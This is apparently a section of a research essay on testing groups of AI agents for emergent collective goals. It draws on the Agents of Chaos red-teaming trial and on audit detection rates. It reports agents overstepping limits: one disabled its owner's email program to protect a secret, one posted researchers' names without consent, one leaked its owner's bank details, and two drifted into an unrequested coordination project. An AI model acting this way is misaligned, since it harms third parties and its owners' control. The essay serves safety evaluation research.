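Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, went almost directly to live use, although on isolated machines and mostly among researchers. In February 2026, they set up six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, with email accounts, lasting memory, a shared chat server and almost unlimited control of their own machines. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The trial had no matched runs because its purpose was to find examples of failures, not to estimate how often they occur.

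In the most relevant episode, two agents appeared to be answering each other without end, and their alarmed owner shut one of them down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages. Someone who saw only the agents' messages would have wrongly concluded that the agents were keeping the conversation going on their own.

The researchers then tried to produce such a loop on purpose. They told two agents, Ash and Flux, to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. The exchange lasted at least nine days, and the agents began designing a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for. Shapira and colleagues describe this as working towards new goals.

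Flux and Ash's draft protocol is a good candidate for a perturbation experiment, but it is not yet evidence of a collective goal. The conversation started with a question about how agents coordinate, and the instruction to keep asking questions would have kept almost any topic going. Flux had also scheduled a program to check indefinitely for messages from Ash, so the program could have restored contact after an interruption whatever the agents were aiming for. An experimenter could cancel the instruction, switch off the program and delete the draft protocol from one agent's memory. If the two agents still returned to the project, and pairs that started with a question about cooking did not, the protocol would look more like a collective goal.

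The rest of the trial gives little sign that the agents had goals of their own. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely scheduled work for themselves unless their owners told them to.

It shows how a live test can harm people who never agreed to take part. One agent published a post that named six researchers without their consent. Another gave a stranger its owner's bank details, which were fictional. The agent Ash, trying to protect a secret, disabled its own email program, which its owner had to repair by hand.

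### Eight correct alarms out of 58

Suppose a company or regulator applies the whole procedure to 1,000 systems, 1% of which have an emergent collective goal. In this invented example, the test detects 80% of these goals and raises a false alarm for 5% of the other systems.

| | Has such a goal | Has no such goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test raises an alarm | 8 | 49.5 | 57.5 |
| Test raises no alarm | 2 | 940.5 | 942.5 |

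The test flags about 58 systems, but only 8 of them have the goal, so an alarm is correct about 14% of the time even though the test sounds accurate. False alarms outnumber correct ones because there are 99 times as many systems without the goal as with it. *The Verification Tax* (2026) finds a similar barrier in AI auditing generally, where checking a system takes more resources as its errors become rarer.

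The invented rates are plausible for an easier problem. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) used a language model to look for harmful actions in records of agents' work. The model detected 81.5% of the unsafe records and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. A tuned version detected 72.8% and wrongly flagged 5.9%. At the tuned version's rates, a test would flag about 66 of the 1,000 systems, 7 of them correctly. A test for a group's goal would probably do worse, because the goal has to be inferred, whereas a harmful action is visible in the record.

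A second test on the flagged systems would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. With the same rates, it would flag about 9 of the 58, and 6 of those would have the goal. But the same feature of a system could easily cause errors in both tests. For example, a team with a hidden spare archive will seem to work around every closure. The follow-up should therefore use a different kind of disturbance, such as a changed payoff, and include a search of the code for backups.

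A more basic problem is that nobody can measure the 80%, because there is no set of systems known to have emergent collective goals. Researchers could train a shared hidden goal into some teams and measure how often the test detects it, but planted goals may be easier or harder to detect than emergent ones. False alarms are easier to measure, because scripted teams and groups of agents that never communicate can serve as systems without a collective goal.

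### Goals that appear only under rare conditions

A group may show a goal only in circumstances that the test doesn't include. OpenAI's agents organised themselves mainly around tasks that were probably impossible, so a trial with only solvable tasks might have shown nothing unusual. If the trigger occurs in one task out of 1,000, running 138 ordinary tasks gives a 13% chance of encountering it at least once, and a 95% chance would take about 3,000 runs. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their much larger samples: a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

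Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each request is to produce a certain behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. The highest probability they find rises predictably as they examine more requests, so they can extrapolate to as many as 1,000 times the number they tested. They developed the method for single requests to a model, and it needs a behaviour that researchers can define beforehand. Neither condition holds when a group whose members react to one another develops a goal that nobody has defined.

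Creating rare conditions is faster than waiting for them. The experimenter can give the team a question with no answer in any source, a deadline it cannot meet, or a checker that rejects everything. But this covers only the conditions somebody thinks of, and some conditions take time to develop. Ash and Flux had already been talking for nine days, and a team that rewrites its file of lessons after every report may act differently by the five-hundredth report. None of the 966 runs in the laboratory experiment would show this, because each starts with an empty file.
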